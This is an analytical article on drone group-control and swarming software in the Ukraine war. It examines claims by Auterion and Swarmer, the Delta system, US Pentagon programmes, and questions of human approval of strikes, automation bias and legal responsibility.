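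The fixed-wing drones' role is less clear. Auterion credits them with reconnaissance and longer-range strikes, while Rozouvan mentions only surveillance and reconnaissance. Meier said that all the FPV drones carried payloads but did not specify what kind. Auterion refers to "human operators" without saying how many, so the number of drones per person is unclear. Its announcement does not mention jamming. If there was none, that would be the most important difference from the Ukrainian front.

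The test is still good evidence of compatibility, because drones from three makers flew one mission under the same software. Auterion had flown a larger group of at least 20 quadcopters a month earlier, during a military exercise in Hawaii, but they were all the same model. A photograph from that exercise shows an operator spotting four vehicles. The operator marked them, and the drones then attacked without further steering.

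In Florida, one operator struck three targets in a coordinated attack. Meier told Rozouvan in January 2026 that the design could support hundreds of drones. That number, like Swarmer's figure of 690, is what the software should be able to handle. The largest group Rozouvan reports is the one in Hawaii.

### What Auterion promised Ukraine

When Auterion introduced Nemyx, it said it would deploy the software in Ukraine with local software and hardware partners. DefenseMirror also reported that the company was supplying more than 33,000 Skynode units to Ukrainian drone forces. This matches a $50 million Pentagon contract from July 2025 for 33,000 AI strike kits for Ukraine (DroneXL, 2025). After the Florida test, Auterion said it had shipped more than 30,000 units, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*.

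If those kits can run Nemyx, a software update could in principle let thousands of separate drones join coordinated groups. But the kits equal only about 1 per cent of the number of FPV drones Ukraine produced in 2025. A kit on an FPV drone normally lasts for one attack, so many of the early kits may no longer exist by the time an update arrives. Shipments of kits also don't show that Ukrainian units fly coordinated groups, because a drone can use a kit for terminal guidance alone.

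Auterion's announcement of the Munich test, three months after the promise, does not mention Ukraine. In February 2026 the company announced a joint venture with the Ukrainian firm Airlogix to build more than 5,000 medium-range drones a year in Germany. Rozouvan reports in *Auterion, Airlogix to produce 5,000 UASs annually as part of JV* that the Ukrainian government had already requested thousands of them. The request shows that Ukraine wants AI-guided drones from Auterion and its partner, but not that Auterion has delivered Nemyx to Ukrainian units or that they have used it in combat.

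### How Delta links drones through their crews

Ukraine already connects drones from many makers in another way, through Delta, the armed forces' battlefield information system. Delta combines drone video, intercepted radio messages and satellite images, and shows targets on a shared digital map. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes how a Ukrainian assault regiment used it. Software at an underground command post put a red frame around a Russian soldier in live drone video as he ran along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared on the map that every nearby unit could see. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air.

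The first drone missed. The duty officer then shared the position and the footage with two other units, whose crews could try next. After a failed attack, a swarm's software would have to decide which drone goes next and pass on the first drone's footage, as people did here.

This arrangement avoids most of the compatibility problem because each crew reads the target from Delta and steers its own drone, so the drones do not have to exchange messages or use the same flight software. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May that the system "fully integrates every single drone" into one network. That fairly describes how information moves, but a drone's connection to the network does not mean that Delta can steer it.

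Delta mainly saves time before an attack begins. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds. It now takes three to five minutes, partly because units no longer relay the information through a chain of radio calls. After the report arrives, a drone may still have to fly for 20 minutes to reach the target. Having a drone already at a waiting point shortens that delay, so Delta and group control work well together.

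Delta also keeps a history of each target. One officer clicked on a Russian howitzer and could see when it was first spotted, how often it had been attacked and by which Ukrainian units. The next crew can use this history to avoid attacking a gun that is already disabled or repeating a method that failed.

### Planning flights with Mission Control

Officials describe Mission Control, a tool inside Delta, as a single system for planning, carrying out and reporting drone operations. According to *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*, crews enter the type of drone, the launch site, the route and the task. The system turns these entries into reports, which replace paper ones and let commanders analyse the effects of strikes sooner.

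A shared plan can help keep drones apart, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose two crews plan to cross the same field, one at 14:10 and the other at 14:15. If the first drone takes off five minutes late, both drones reach the field at the same time. To avoid a collision, someone or something has to know where the drones are at that moment and change the course of at least one. Group software such as Nemyx or Swarmer's does this in flight.

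| | What it handles | Who or what steers the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Video, positions and targets on a shared map | Each drone's own crew and software |
| Mission Control | Planned flights and reports on them | Each drone's own crew and software |
| Nemyx | Routes, timing and the division of targets in flight | Software, after an operator's order |

The systems can be connected. Delta could send a target to a group's operator, and the group could send back video and positions for other units to see. In Munich, Auterion fed live data into ATAK, a map application that American forces use, and offered it to other systems in a format called Cursor on Target. Each message gives an object's type and location and the time when the information was valid. A common format makes it easier to display a group on another system's map, but displaying the drones does not let the map's users control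 them. Auterion's announcement does not name Delta. Its earlier promise to fit Nemyx into the Ukrainian "ecosystem" may have referred to Delta, but DefenseMirror's report does not say so.

The distinction could become less clear as Ukraine adds AI to Delta. If software assigned each target to a crew, it would be dividing tasks among drones even though people still flew them. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the American research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is part of the weapon system. On that view, how automated a drone unit is depends on the command post as well as the aircraft. In the attack that Méheut and Konovalova describe, software helped find the soldier, but a duty officer passed the target on to the other teams.

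### How companies sell the software

Swarmer sells licences to drone makers such as Meta Bureau, which can add the autonomy package to a drone later. This suits makers whose customers do not all want coordinated groups. It also means the number of licences sold is a poor guide to how many drones can coordinate.

A licence tied to one drone costs much more per mission if the drone flies only once. At an invented price of $150, the licence would cost $3 per mission on a bomber that completes 50 missions. On an FPV drone that destroys itself, it would cost $150 per mission, or $600 per success if one attack in four succeeds. Most of this difference would disappear if the maker could transfer the licence to a replacement drone.

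Auterion's strike kits combine software with hardware. If the Pentagon's $50 million contract covered only the kits, each cost about $1,500, more than twice the price of the $700 piloted night drone with target lock that Sine's chief executive used for comparison. The products are not equivalent, but the price difference helps explain why a unit might keep such kits for difficult targets.

### The Pentagon's software for mixed groups

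The United States is trying to solve the same compatibility problem for its own forces. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a programme for software that would let one operator direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the announcement, reports that the programme focuses on connecting vehicles rather than developing a new one. The software must work with different types of vehicle and help the operator understand what they are doing.

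The announcement doesn't give the number of vehicles per operator or any measured reduction in workload. The department will publish results when the competition behind the programme ends. Until then, the announcement is better evidence of the Pentagon's goals than of the software's capabilities.

That competition began in January. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million in prizes and planned a series of increasingly difficult rounds (DIU, 2026). Companies that fail a round drop out, while successful ones can move directly to further contracts. The Pentagon is paying for demonstrated results before it commits to buying the software on a large scale.

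The software is supposed to accept orders by voice, text or touch. Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as an AI intermediary that turns plain English into detailed commands for the vehicles. In theory, a service member without special training could direct a whole group. Today, each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the simplest tasks.

Such software has to work out details that an order in ordinary language leaves out. "Search the north bank and stay away from the village until I call" does not specify which vehicles should go, how far the north bank extends or how close they may come to the village. Waiting for a call also requires a working radio link. In Ukrainian group control, the operator avoids some of this ambiguity by marking an area on a map. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare, said when the competition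 began that operators should use plain language instead of "clicking through menus". A map may still be the quicker way to show exactly where the village ends.

Even after the order is translated, each vehicle has to receive its commands in a form its own software can use. The Department of War's memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* creates an office whose responsibilities include swarming software. The memorandum also directs the office to coordinate data architecture, communications standards and interface design with the department's other drone programmes.

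## What has been shown in combat, and does it count as swarming?

The clearest published benefit of group control at the front is in carrying supplies. Attacks are harder to judge because most accounts come from companies or leave out the results. In Lasar's Group, one pilot controls up to five bombers, but Mukhina doesn't give the number of raids or successful strikes. The pilots Chivers watched using Pasika were training. Swarmer claims more than 100,000 combat missions. Specialists disagree about whether Ukraine has used swarms in combat at all.

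### Twice as many deliveries in a month

On 6 November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that the Da Vinci Wolves had doubled their cargo deliveries within a month by using group control. The battalion was among the first to use the technology systematically for supply flights. This report is more useful than a test-range demonstration because it describes a result from a named unit at the front.

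However, the ministry did not say how many deliveries were made. A rise from 10 to 20 could come from a few days of better weather or a handful of extra drones, but a rise from 300 to 600 would be much harder to explain that way. It also did not give the cargo's weight or the number of drones lost. If each drone carried half as much as before, the battalion would have doubled its deliveries without moving more supplies.

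The ministry did not name the supplier either, so the result is not evidence for any particular company's product. The ministry also wants to expand the use of group control, which gives it a reason to publicise a good month.

A doubling is plausible, though. In a hypothetical case, a pilot steers a cargo drone by hand for 15 minutes each way. If software cut those 30 minutes to three, one pilot could in theory handle ten times as many deliveries. A unit that managed only twice as many would have run into another limit, such as the number of drones or the time needed to load them. That would fit Kupriienko's view that physical preparation holds back larger groups, but the ministry's figure is too vague to confirm it.

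Supply flights are also easier to automate than attacks, since the crew knows the destination before launch and nobody has to identify a target. The battalion's experience is therefore evidence that the automatic flight and shared interface work, but it is little evidence that the software can coordinate a strike.

Reconnaissance has some of the same advantages. Chulyk, who sells equipment for reconnaissance flights, estimates that they account for 70 to 80 per cent of the need for autonomy. That figure describes demand, not the number of flights. But if the estimate is roughly right, much of the use of group control may not involve attacks, and a high number of missions would not necessarily mean many coordinated strikes.

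### Swarmer's 100,000 missions

Swarmer publishes the largest mission count. According to DroneXL (2026), the company put its total at more than 82,000 in October 2025. By February 2026, Swarmer claimed more than 100,000 missions since its software first entered combat in April 2024. Swarmer (2026) repeated that figure when it announced its third-quarter results in November.

| Date | Missions claimed | Monthly average since April 2024 |
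|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 82,000 | About 4,600 |
| February 2026 | More than 100,000 | About 4,500 |
| November 2026 | More than 100,000 | About 3,200 |

The averages are accurate only if the claimed totals are exact. The October and February figures are consistent with each other and imply about 150 missions a day. At that pace, the total would have reached about 140,000 by November. Swarmer may not have updated the round number in its standard company description, or Ukrainian units may have used the software less in 2026.

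#### What counts as a mission

In February, Swarmer said its technology had "completed" the missions, but in November it said its autonomy software had "supported" them. Neither statement defines a mission or distinguishes drones flying in groups from drones flying alone. A single drone that finds its own way to a target uses autonomy software but doesn't coordinate with other drones.

The number of group missions that a total of 100,000 could represent depends heavily on the definition. The table shows the possible numbers if every group had three drones, Swarmer's usual number in combat. The 5 per cent in the last row is an invented figure.

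| What Swarmer might count as one mission | Group missions in a total of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| A joint flight by three drones | 100,000 |
| Each drone's flight, with all drones in groups of three | About 33,000 |
| Each drone's flight, with 5 per cent of flights in groups of three | About 1,700 |

The only user account that gives some sense of scale comes from the Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times by September 2025. A month later, Swarmer claimed 82,000 missions. If every mission was a joint flight, it would take about 820 units with a hundred missions each to reach that total. If only 5 per cent of the flights were in groups of three, about 14 such units would be enough. Other units may have used the software far more often, so this comparison can't establish how many missions were group attacks, but it shows how widely or how often units would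 have had to use the software for most of them to be.

Swarmer could have a good reason to count every flight. DroneXL reports that data from each mission goes back into the company's machine-learning models. A lone drone that flies through heavy jamming may provide data as useful for improving navigation as a group does. The total could therefore be an accurate measure of Swarmer's experience without showing how much of it involved swarming.

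#### The figure in the share prospectus

Swarmer (2026) repeated the claim in the March prospectus for its first public share sale. The number carries more weight there than in an advertisement, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks lawsuits. But the cover carries the standard notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

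The claim appears in a letter from the non-executive chairman, Erik Prince, who founded the private military company Blackwater. Prince wrote that investors were "rightly skeptical of unproven claims" and cited the missions in response. He does not say in the letter how many missions involved several drones, or how many of them succeeded.

### What the revenue adds

Swarmer had revenue of $310,000 in 2025 and lost $8.5 million, according to RazomUA's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*. If units flew about 4,500 missions a month throughout the year, its revenue was less than $6 per mission.

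This looks suspiciously low, but it does not disprove the mission count, because Swarmer sells licences to drone makers and does not charge for each flight. At the invented licence price of $150 used earlier, $310,000 would pay for about 2,070 drones. Each would have to fly 26 missions to reach the year's total, which is possible for a bomber that returns to its crew but not for an FPV drone that destroys itself on its first attack. Swarmer may also have supplied some software free to units helping to test it.

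Alex Fink, Swarmer's president, gave another explanation on an earnings call in May, saying that the company records revenue when customers produce and deploy their drones, which can be long after they sign a contract (transcribed by MarketBeat, 2026). This explains why large orders might not yet appear in the accounts, but it explains the missions less well, because a drone that has flown in combat has already been produced and deployed.

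Revenue also did not track missions during 2025. Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) and *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) give quarterly figures that put revenue at about $249,000 for the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $61,000 for the second half. Yet the claimed total grew by at least 4,000 missions a month between October and February, if both published figures are roughly accurate. Customers may have kept flying missions under older licences that brought in no new revenue.

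| Quarter | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $110,704 | $0.7 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $138,206 | $1.6 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $20,325 | $4.5 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $216,413 | $7.3 million |

Swarmer's revenue collapsed in early 2026 because a major Ukrainian customer was winding down its business with the company. If that customer's drones also flew many of the missions, its departure could explain why the published mission total stopped rising. Quartr does not name the customer or give a number of flights, so this is only a possibility.

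Swarmer's sales recovered in the second quarter, but its revenue for the first half of 2026 was still about 5 per cent lower than a year earlier, while it spent much more on staff, research and the costs of being a public company. Quartr reports that it had $25.3 million in cash at the end of June, mostly from selling shares. Investors were paying for most of its work, rather than armies or drone makers, and RazomUA calls the combat missions the company's main argument to those investors. The missions' importance to investors is a reason to want a clearer definition of a mission, though it is not evidence that the count is false.

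### Why specialists disagree about swarms

In September 2025, press reports described Swarmer's attacks as the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. Ten months later, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's head of electronic and cyber warfare, told Rozouvan that "swarming software exists, but it is not combat proven yet". Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, wrote in 2026 that swarms had appeared in live-fire trials but not at any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov found "elements of real swarm behavior" in Swarmer's small groups.

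Much of this disagreement is about the word.

| | What makes a group a swarm | Judgement on the war so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlenko | AI coordinates several drones in a strike without an operator's involvement | The software exists, but combat has not proven it |
| Tollast | The drones are collectively intelligent and react to new situations by themselves | No use on a meaningful scale |
| Veselov | Autonomous drones carry out a common mission with limited human control | Elements of swarming in small groups, but not at scale |

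Analysts can agree on what happened in a mission and still disagree about whether it was swarming, because they define the term differently. For example, an operator might approve a trench as the target and let software choose which of two bombers attacks it. Under Pavlenko's definition this is not swarming, because an operator is involved in the strike. Veselov can count it as partly a swarm, because the operator's control is limited and the software assigns the task. For Tollast, it would depend on how the drones respond to something unexpected, such as the loss of the closer bomber.

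Tollast also uses "swarm" more loosely, writing that swarms are "better understood" as a combination of software and hardware that lets one operator control several machines. He calls this "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", and it covers most of what Ukrainian companies sell as group control. This definition could suggest that Ukraine uses swarms regularly, but a few lines later he writes that Ukraine lacks them, because there he means collectively intelligent drones.

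"Combat proven" is ambiguous too. Swarmer's software has been used in combat, and Pavlenko may have meant that nobody has yet shown it to work reliably there. Prince calls the platform "battle-tested" in his letter in the Swarmer prospectus, which is compatible with that reading, since a product can be tested without passing. Pavlenko's remark should not be read as a verdict on Swarmer, because it came in an interview mainly about Russian drones, and the published part does not mention the company.

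#### The disagreement about facts

Whether swarming has reached a meaningful scale depends on what Swarmer counted as well as on how swarming is defined. If Swarmer's count consisted entirely of joint flights by three drones, Ukrainian units would have flown about 150 group missions a day, using about 450 drones. Ukraine made roughly 8,200 FPV drones a day in 2025. The comparison is loose because bombers can be reused, but 450 drones a day would be hard to dismiss as a trial. Tollast's view that swarming has had no meaningful scale would then be wrong, at least for groups with some ability to divide their tasks. If the count consists mainly of flights by single drones, it could be accurate and Tollast could still be right.

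Nobody outside the company can tell from the published totals which is the case. Tollast doesn't say how many group attacks would be meaningful or estimate how many have taken place.

Veselov writes that Swarmer's drones can divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves, respond to losses and change their routes without a separate order for each decision. He describes these abilities in general terms and gives no example of a mission in which one drone was lost and another took its place. Kupriienko has made similar statements about the software. These descriptions of what the software can do are weaker evidence that drones have taken over one another's tasks under fire than an account of a specific case would be.

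In Swarmer's "kill box" mode, no person approves each target. If several coordinated drones repeatedly completed successful combat missions in this mode, that would come very close to what Pavlenko considers unproven. The published accounts of attacks on trenches look more like the mode in which an operator approves the target, so they do not contradict him.

Specialists mostly agree on the question of size. Veselov considers Swarmer's current combat use tactical, meaning it affects small local fights, and writes that neither Ukraine nor Russia has crossed the threshold to swarm warfare at scale. He mentions groups of three, eight and 25 drones, but the group of 25 flew in a test. He sets a demanding standard for large-scale swarm warfare. The drones must share information, reassign tasks, adapt to losses and work through jamming, and their attacks must also have repeatable effects on the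 wider war, so a group of three could meet the first four conditions and still fail the last.

### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's best-known attack by many drones involved very little coordination among the drones themselves. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, using 117 FPV drones it had placed deep inside Russia beforehand. The targets included long-range bombers that Russia uses to launch missiles at Ukrainian cities.

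RUSI describes Spiderweb as "swarm-like" and its drones as partly autonomous, with autopilot software and machine vision, which lets a computer recognise objects in camera images. But a drone can fly itself or recognise an aircraft without exchanging information with other drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on the day of the attack that a corresponding number of operators had taken part. That is about one operator per drone, so the operation did not reduce the number of pilots needed in the way that group control does.

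Veselov attributes the success to the plan, which took 18 months to prepare and covered the choice of targets, the deception, the transport and the timing. He also points to a middle ground between a simple salvo and a swarm, in which drones follow synchronised plans without communicating.

Starting close to the target makes good timing much easier. If two drones take off together 5 kilometres from an airfield, one flying at 90 kilometres an hour and the other at 80, they arrive 25 seconds apart, which is too small a difference to need software to correct it.

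The operation also shows that a mission count is a poor measure of military effect. Its 117 drones are fewer than the missions that Swarmer's figures imply for a single day, yet they damaged some of the most valuable aircraft in the Russian air force. But Ukraine could hardly repeat the attack a week later, because Russia now knows the method and another operation might need another long preparation. Militarnyi therefore distinguishes a single exceptional strike from a lasting capability. A unit can use software for small groups again the next day, although such software is much less spectacular.

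### Drones that carry other drones

A larger vehicle can also bring several attack drones close to a target. In late May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up reported the first autonomous missions of its GOGOL-M, a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres. A few days later, Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, announced that such a drone had passed battlefield tests. He said the system could by itself find and strike targets, including aircraft and air-defence systems. The carrier could return for another flight if it released its drones within 100 kilometres.

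The Institute for the Study of War judged that the system's real effectiveness and autonomy were still unclear. Even if it worked as described, it would not necessarily be a swarm. Two FPV drones released near an airfield might pick the same aircraft. To divide the targets, they would have to exchange messages, follow different instructions from the carrier or search separate areas. Fedorov's announcement, as the institute reports it, explains how the drones find targets but not how they divide them.

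Ukraine has had more clearly established success with drones launched from uncrewed boats. Tollast writes that these drones have destroyed expensive air defences in raids that commandos in inflatable boats might once have carried out. He uses this example to argue that coordinated machines matter even though there are no true swarms in Ukraine. The boats bring the drones within range of their targets, which helps whether or not the drones can divide tasks among themselves.

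His other example is a long-range attack in which one operator with a planning app could direct dozens of fixed-wing drones, saving much of the time needed to prepare a large salvo. The drones might also respond automatically to danger in simple ways, such as changing course when they meet jamming. This would improve an attack without giving the group anything like collective intelligence.

### Why Russian drones arrive at different times

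Russia launches far more drones at once than any Ukrainian group-control system has handled in combat, but numbers alone do not make these attacks swarms. Pavlenko told Rozouvan that Russian forces try to launch hundreds of drones simultaneously, but that the drones "do not arrive simultaneously" after flying 200 kilometres. This gives defenders time to react.

Small differences in speed are enough to separate the drones' arrival times. In an invented example, one drone flies the 200 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour and arrives after 67 minutes. Another meets a headwind that slows it to 160 and arrives after 75 minutes. An air-defence crew then has eight minutes between the two drones, compared with 25 seconds near the airfield.

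Drones that coordinated in flight could arrive together, because the faster one could wait for the slower one. Drones could also arrive together without exchanging messages if a planner gave them all the same arrival time and each adjusted its own speed. Simultaneous arrival would therefore not prove that Russia had a swarm, although Pavlenko's observation is good evidence that these attacks lack close coordination.

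Russia can benefit from a salvo that arrives over a longer period. According to Militarnyi, Russia mixes armed drones with decoys such as the Gerbera and varies their routes and heights. The aim is to overload tracking systems and make defenders use up interceptors, even on drones without warheads. A steady stream over an hour may exhaust a stock of interceptors as well as one short wave would. Timing matters much more for overwhelming a crew that can engage only a few targets at a time.

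Tollast writes that Russia's largest salvos seem less efficient than its smaller ones and links this to a lack of planning software, but he gives no figures. One possible reason, suggested by Pavlenko's account, is that larger salvos are harder to time. They may also run out of good targets or meet better-prepared defenders.

Pavlenko said that at least once a week, Russia combines waves of Shahed-type drones with jet-powered drones, ballistic missiles and other attack drones linked by a mesh network. He calls this a "combination attack" and says it is not a swarm. The network could bring the attack closer to group control if it lets an operator redirect a drone in flight from the route its crew set before launch. The attack would become a swarm only if the drones used the network to divide targets among themselves. Veselov reports that some decoys may already relay messages, but finds no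 public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds reassign targets or reorganise an attack among themselves.

Jet-powered drones such as the Geran-4 and Geran-5 leave defenders less time to respond, but flying faster doesn't make a group of drones coordinated.

### The Russian drones with coloured wings

The best candidate for a Russian swarm is much smaller than these salvos, a group of six drones with coloured wings that a Ukrainian specialist observed in May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War describes a drone with a 3-kilogram warhead and a range of up to 80 kilometres, or more than 100 in a version with a petrol engine. The drone navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, and an onboard computer analyses its video to choose a target. This description matches the drone that Ukrainian specialists call the V2U, although the institute does not use that name.

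If the drones do recognise one another by their wing colours, a drone could see which vehicle another member of its group was attacking and choose a different one, without sending a radio message that an enemy could jam. The method would be limited in darkness or cloud, or when the drones were far apart. It would also be hard to verify, because there would be no radio messages between the drones to intercept, and investigators could find a camera and a powerful computer in a wreck without necessarily learning what the software did with them. The wing colours could equally help the drones to avoid collisions while each one picked its target independently.

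If Russia had kept up the reported pace of 30 to 50 launches a day for a year, it would have used about 11,000 to 18,000 of these drones, and Ukrainian specialists would have had many chances to study how the groups behaved. But in July 2026, fourteen months after the sighting, Pavlenko said that Russian forces had "not realised this capability yet".

Both accounts can be accurate. Pavlenko may have known about the drones and concluded that they attacked individually, or the tests may have ended without producing a system that Russia could use regularly. His definition requires drones to choose targets without an operator, so it would not exclude these drones for doing so. But the 2025 account describes no case in which one drone's choice of target changed because of what another had done.

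## Who decides on a strike, and who is responsible?

A strike involves four decisions: where to search, what counts as a target, whether to attack it, and which drone attacks when. A person can make some of them and leave the rest to software. The table shows who makes each decision, as far as published accounts show. Swarmer has two columns because its software can work in two modes.

| Decision | Manual FPV flight | Pasika | Swarmer, "seek and hit" | Swarmer, "kill box" |
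|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search | The unit and its pilot | The pilots, who choose a waiting point | The operator, who sets a zone | An officer, who draws a zone |
| What counts as a target | The crew | The pilot who takes control | A person who marks it in the video | Software, inside the zone |
| Whether to strike | The crew | The same pilot | The operator | The officer, in advance for the whole zone |
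| Which drone strikes, and when | The pilots and their unit | The pilots | Software | Software |

The seek-and-hit column is the least certain, because some accounts of Swarmer's missions credit the reconnaissance drone with identifying the target.

The choices of drone and timing in the last row can affect who gets hurt, because the drone determines the size of the explosion and the timing determines who is nearby.

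Developers can also influence what counts as a target, long before a flight. The New York Times reported that X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has trained software to find a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank and hit it without a pilot at the controls. Once people have decided that oil tanks are targets, the software identifies whether the object in front of the camera is one.

### How much time is there to approve a target?

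Before a Bumblebee attack on a warehouse in the occupied village of Borysivka, a pilot with the call sign Lipa pointed the drone's camera at one side of a building. His navigator, Bober, checked the picture and a digital map, and agreed it was the right place. Lipa waited for Bober's agreement before flipping the switch that let the software attack.

A single operator who controls a group has much less time to check each target. Suppose eight drones with terminal guidance must strike eight targets within two minutes, and one operator has to approve all of them. That leaves 15 seconds per target, including the time to switch between camera pictures. Operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment needed an average of 82 seconds to solve one drone's problem. At that rate, eight approvals would take about 11 minutes. The comparison is rough, because changing a flight plan can take longer than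 answering yes or no, but it suggests that an operator can check very little in 15 seconds.

The software's default when the operator doesn't respond also matters. When the simulated drones needed an order to fire, some operators forgot to give it. The most automated version fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The study's average queue of 35 seconds would leave no time to object, though the queue may have been shorter in that version.

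A company could truthfully say that a human supervises its drones whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. But if the operator is overloaded, requiring approval means an attack may be missed, while relying on a veto means an attack may go ahead unchecked.

### Trust in the software's suggestions

The Bumblebee's software draws bright green squares around possible targets in the video, including soldiers, bunkers and vehicles. Pilots said the software often found possible targets before they did, according to *Ukranian Drones*, an online copy of Chivers's article. This saves time, but it also directs the pilot's attention to the squares, so a civilian standing outside them may be easier to overlook.

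People who work with such software can come to rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Accurate software may even encourage this. Suppose that 95 of every 100 objects the software marks are military. An operator who approves all of them will be right 95 times, while one who spends a minute checking each will take an hour and 40 minutes to correct at most five mistakes. The operator learns from experience to approve quickly, even though the purpose of human approval is to catch those five mistakes.

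Government experts at United Nations talks in Geneva agreed in September 2026 that states should take measures against automation bias, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. One simple measure would be to record how often operators reject the software's suggestions. A very low rate could mean that the suggestions are excellent or that operators are not checking them, so someone would also have to review a sample of the approved targets.

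### Can the operator still call off the attack?

In NORDA's test with the moving car, the pilot twice let the software dive the drone at the vehicle and took back control just before impact. He could change his mind until the last moment because the radio link was working.

At Borysivka, the Bumblebee lost its connection during the dive, and the software completed the attack alone. A second drone filmed the explosion. If a civilian had come out of the building in those last seconds, the crew might have seen them on the second drone's video but could not have stopped the attacking drone.

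The unit had chosen a drone that could finish an attack by itself because Russian jammers had already defeated two attempts with ordinary drones. If a drone breaks off whenever it loses the link, the operator keeps the final say, but a jammer beside the target can stop every attack. If the drone continues, the operator can't cancel the attack once the link fails. Better software can't remove this trade-off, though a shorter automatic approach reduces the risk. At 110 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in about 13 seconds and 2,000 metres in about 65. When NORDA extended its module's range from 400 to 2,000 metres, it also gave the scene around the target five times as long to change after approval.

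A fibre-optic cable largely avoids the problem, as long as it doesn't break. If the controls allow it, the operator of a system such as Hydra could therefore be better able to abort an attack than one who depends on radio.

Even without jamming, the operator on Swarmer's trench missions can transmit to the group only once a minute. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cross a kill box 500 metres wide in 36 seconds, so if the same limit applied there, the car could enter and leave between two transmissions. The officer's assurance that the zone contains no civilians could therefore become false before anyone could correct it.

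### Responsibility after a handover

In the summer of 2025, a ground crew prepared and released a Bumblebee drone outside Kharkiv, and a Khartia Brigade team in another part of the country flew it over the internet. It hit a Russian military van about 480 kilometres from the pilot.

Handover within a group can divide a mission further. In an invented case, pilot A sends two armed drones to a waiting point near a village at 14:00. Ten minutes later, A sees on video that a family is living in a farmhouse by the road, then turns to another task. At 14:20 a Russian ammunition truck parks beside the house. Pilot B, who works from another building, approves the truck as a target. The software was going to send the drone with the smaller bomb, but that drone's battery has run low, so the software sends the one with the larger bomb. The explosion destroys the truck and the house.

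Pilot B approved the strike without knowing about the family. Pilot A knew about the family but not about the truck. A commander let them work without a rule for passing on such information, and an engineer wrote software that could change the bomb after approval. Each of them can blame someone else, and the last person to touch the controls may not have made the worst mistake.

The experts in Geneva agreed that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots had welcomed that principle in the draft in March (*Box V*, 2026). The principle rules out blaming the software but does not divide responsibility among pilot A, pilot B, the commander and the engineer.

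The app could help investigators by recording who controlled each drone at each moment, what the software changed and which warnings the pilots exchanged. It could also require pilot A to attach a note about the farmhouse to the map and pilot B to read it before taking control. Investigators could then establish what pilot B had been told, but they could not tell from a record of a five-second approval how carefully pilot B had looked.

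### The law applied to the farmhouse

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whether a pilot or software steers the drone. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take practical steps to spare civilians.

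Under the rule of distinction, the ammunition truck is a military target and the farmhouse and the family are not. Being parked beside them does not make the truck immune, but nobody may treat the house as part of the target.

Proportionality has to be judged for each attack. Pilot B has to weigh the value of destroying one truckload of ammunition against the probable deaths of a family, and B can't do that without knowing that the family is there. A rule that ranks drones by distance, battery and munitions doesn't take account of the people in the house. A strike that was proportionate with the smaller bomb may also be excessive with the larger one, so the software should have requested a new approval when it changed drones.

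Before attacking, B could ask A what the earlier video had shown, or wait until the truck drives on. Group control can make waiting easier. A pilot with a single FPV drone and a low battery has to attack soon or lose the chance. A pilot with several drones at a waiting point can watch the truck and attack it later on an empty stretch of road. The software let B decide without knowing what A knew, but it could also have helped to save the family.

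In a kill box, an officer would have to make these judgements in advance for every target the drones might find. That is easier for a trench in an empty field than for a road through a village. Someone would also have to keep watching the zone, because the judgements hold only while the situation stays the same.

### The dispute over letting software select targets

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York and vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, told The New York Times that the ability to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed". Pasika does not cross that line, because pilots choose the targets, but Swarmer's kill box does. The line is harder to apply when an operator approves each of the software's suggestions after a glance, because the operator formally selects the target but the software has done most of the selecting.

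Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said that the country's defenders had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. "We need to develop and buy more autonomous drones," he said. The Borysivka attack partly supports him, because a drone that could finish the attack on its own got through after two piloted drones had failed. But people had chosen the target building. The need to overcome jamming is a strong argument for automatic steering but a much weaker one for automatic target selection.

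The shortage of soldiers makes a stronger case for automatic target selection, because a unit may not have enough people to look at every target. Swarmer's president has written that an operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage, but the company also says that three people can do the work of nine. If both are true, each remaining operator has more to approve. In a kill box, operators do not approve individual targets, so the president's assurance does not describe everything the company's software can do.

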